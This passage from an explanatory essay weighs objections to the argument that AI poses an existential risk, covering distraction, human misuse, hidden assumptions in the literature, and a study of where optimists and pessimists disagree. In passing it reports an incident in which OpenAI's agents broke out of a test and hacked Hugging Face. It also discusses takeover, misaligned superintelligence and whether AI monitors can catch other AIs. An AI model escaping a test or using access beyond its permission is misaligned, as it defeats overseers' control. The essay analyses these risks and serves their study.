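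They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data might help people who face discrimination without making a takeover any less likely. Their evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer people were talking about extinction. The Jerusalem Post reports that the public has grown especially alarmed since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The effect on other causes might be larger now.

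Even if discussing existential risk distracts people from other problems, that only affects how much attention the risk should get and doesn't show that any premise of the case is false. A fire alarm can distract hospital staff from their patients whether or not there is a fire. The distraction would justify ignoring the risk only if the risk were very small, and finding that out requires examining the premises.

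### Whether human misuse is the real danger

Another objection is that the danger comes from people. An AI without goals of its own could still be dangerous if a terrorist used it to design a weapon or a careless general gave it control of one. Swoboda and colleagues mention that researchers repurposed a drug-discovery AI to generate thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than known ones.

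According to the more ambitious form of the objection, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human recklessness, malice or ignorance. Societies already have good reasons to reduce those failings. On this view, if they succeed, they will have little need to study AI takeovers as well.

It is hard to say what counts as a human frailty. A catastrophe might come from many research groups that each act reasonably but whose discoveries are dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument can call that a failure to coordinate, and so a human frailty. But by that standard nearly every technological disaster results from human frailty, and the advice to reduce it is too broad to act on. The argument was supposed to make it unnecessary to study how a takeover might happen, but researchers would have to do that to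 find out which frailties matter most for AI.

The case for existential risk already includes much human weakness, because its fifth premise covers developers who race each other and ignore warnings. Misuse is an additional route to disaster, so evidence that it is dangerous does not lower the risk from misaligned AI. But work on the two problems competes for money and researchers, and someone who thinks misuse is ten times more likely to cause a catastrophe could reasonably spend most of a budget on preventing it.

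Swoboda and colleagues add that people may be too limited to supervise very advanced AI even if they try hard. Leading experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that some of them must be badly wrong. This disagreement is a reason to doubt both human judgement and confident predictions of doom. The claim that people would have many checkpoints at which to intervene depends on whether they would recognise the danger in time.

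### Whether the case rests on hidden assumptions

Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 and closely read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many authors define AI by comparison with people and then treat the two as rivals. Some papers assume that advanced AI will become conscious or aware of its own mortality, without explaining how. Almost none discusses the chips, money, data centres and political conditions that AI development depends on. The papers instead present AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities simply keep growing.

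The criticism about consciousness applies to some of those papers but not to the main argument, which doesn't depend on whether machines can have experiences.

The omission of material conditions is a better objection. If a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of advanced chips, or investors stopped paying for data centres, AI might take much longer to become dangerous. Work outside the sample considers such limits. Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion mainly by their assumptions about chips and factories, and most of the dispute over METR's findings concerned computing power. Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers for their higher standards, but they also note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so their sample misses a large part of it.

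Forecasters can turn hidden assumptions into explicit premises and assign them probabilities. A ten-year chip shortage, for example, would considerably lower the chance of dangerous AI by 2035 but have much less effect on the chance by 2070. Other assumptions affect the later premises. If institutions firmly refuse to give AI control of anything important, Carlsmith's fifth premise becomes less likely even if the first four hold. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to these conditions and less to the worst possible outcome, though they don't claim to have shown that this outcome is impossible.

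### Which premises divide the two camps

Gowers describes arguments about a subject like this as layered. The first layer contains the objections that occur to people immediately, such as that an AI has no wants. The second contains the standard replies, the third the replies to those replies, and so on. Gowers admits to using mostly first-layer arguments until recently. Many public exchanges never get past the first layer, which makes it hard to tell what the two sides disagree about.

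In a study first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak and colleagues analysed what guests said on 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to divide each guest's reasoning into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgements. They then used the models to compare optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and found about 7,500 contradictory pairs.

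Forty percent of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, and 26% were about forecasts. Another 19% were about present facts, although these made up nearly 39% of the premises. Only 11% were about values. The two sides mostly agree about what AI can do today, and they mostly agree that extinction would be terrible.

Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and an analysis of what people say can miss what they leave out. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer unstated premises to reduce the second problem, and two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. An earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal beliefs. It produced little agreement, so knowing the source of a disagreement doesn't necessarily resolve it.

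The pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Their second most common was that technology would outpace human oversight. The optimists most often replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Some added that AI would lack dangerous drives because people design it and it does not evolve. This last argument bears on Carlsmith's third premise, but developers train today's models without writing their goals.

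LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are on opposite sides of this split. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require complex, self-modifying software never to make a serious mistake. LeCun expects each person to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

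Koçak and colleagues trace this dispute to three questions:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could many well-behaved AIs make the failures of a bad one recoverable?
- Does the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies apply when the first failure might be the last?

The first question is about the speed of takeoff, and people will learn a good deal about it as AI takes over more research. The other two bear on Carlsmith's fifth premise, one of the two he puts at 40%. Weaker systems can provide some evidence on those questions, since researchers can test whether one AI reliably catches another's misconduct. But a defense like LeCun's spam filter has to work against an AI much more capable than any tested so far.
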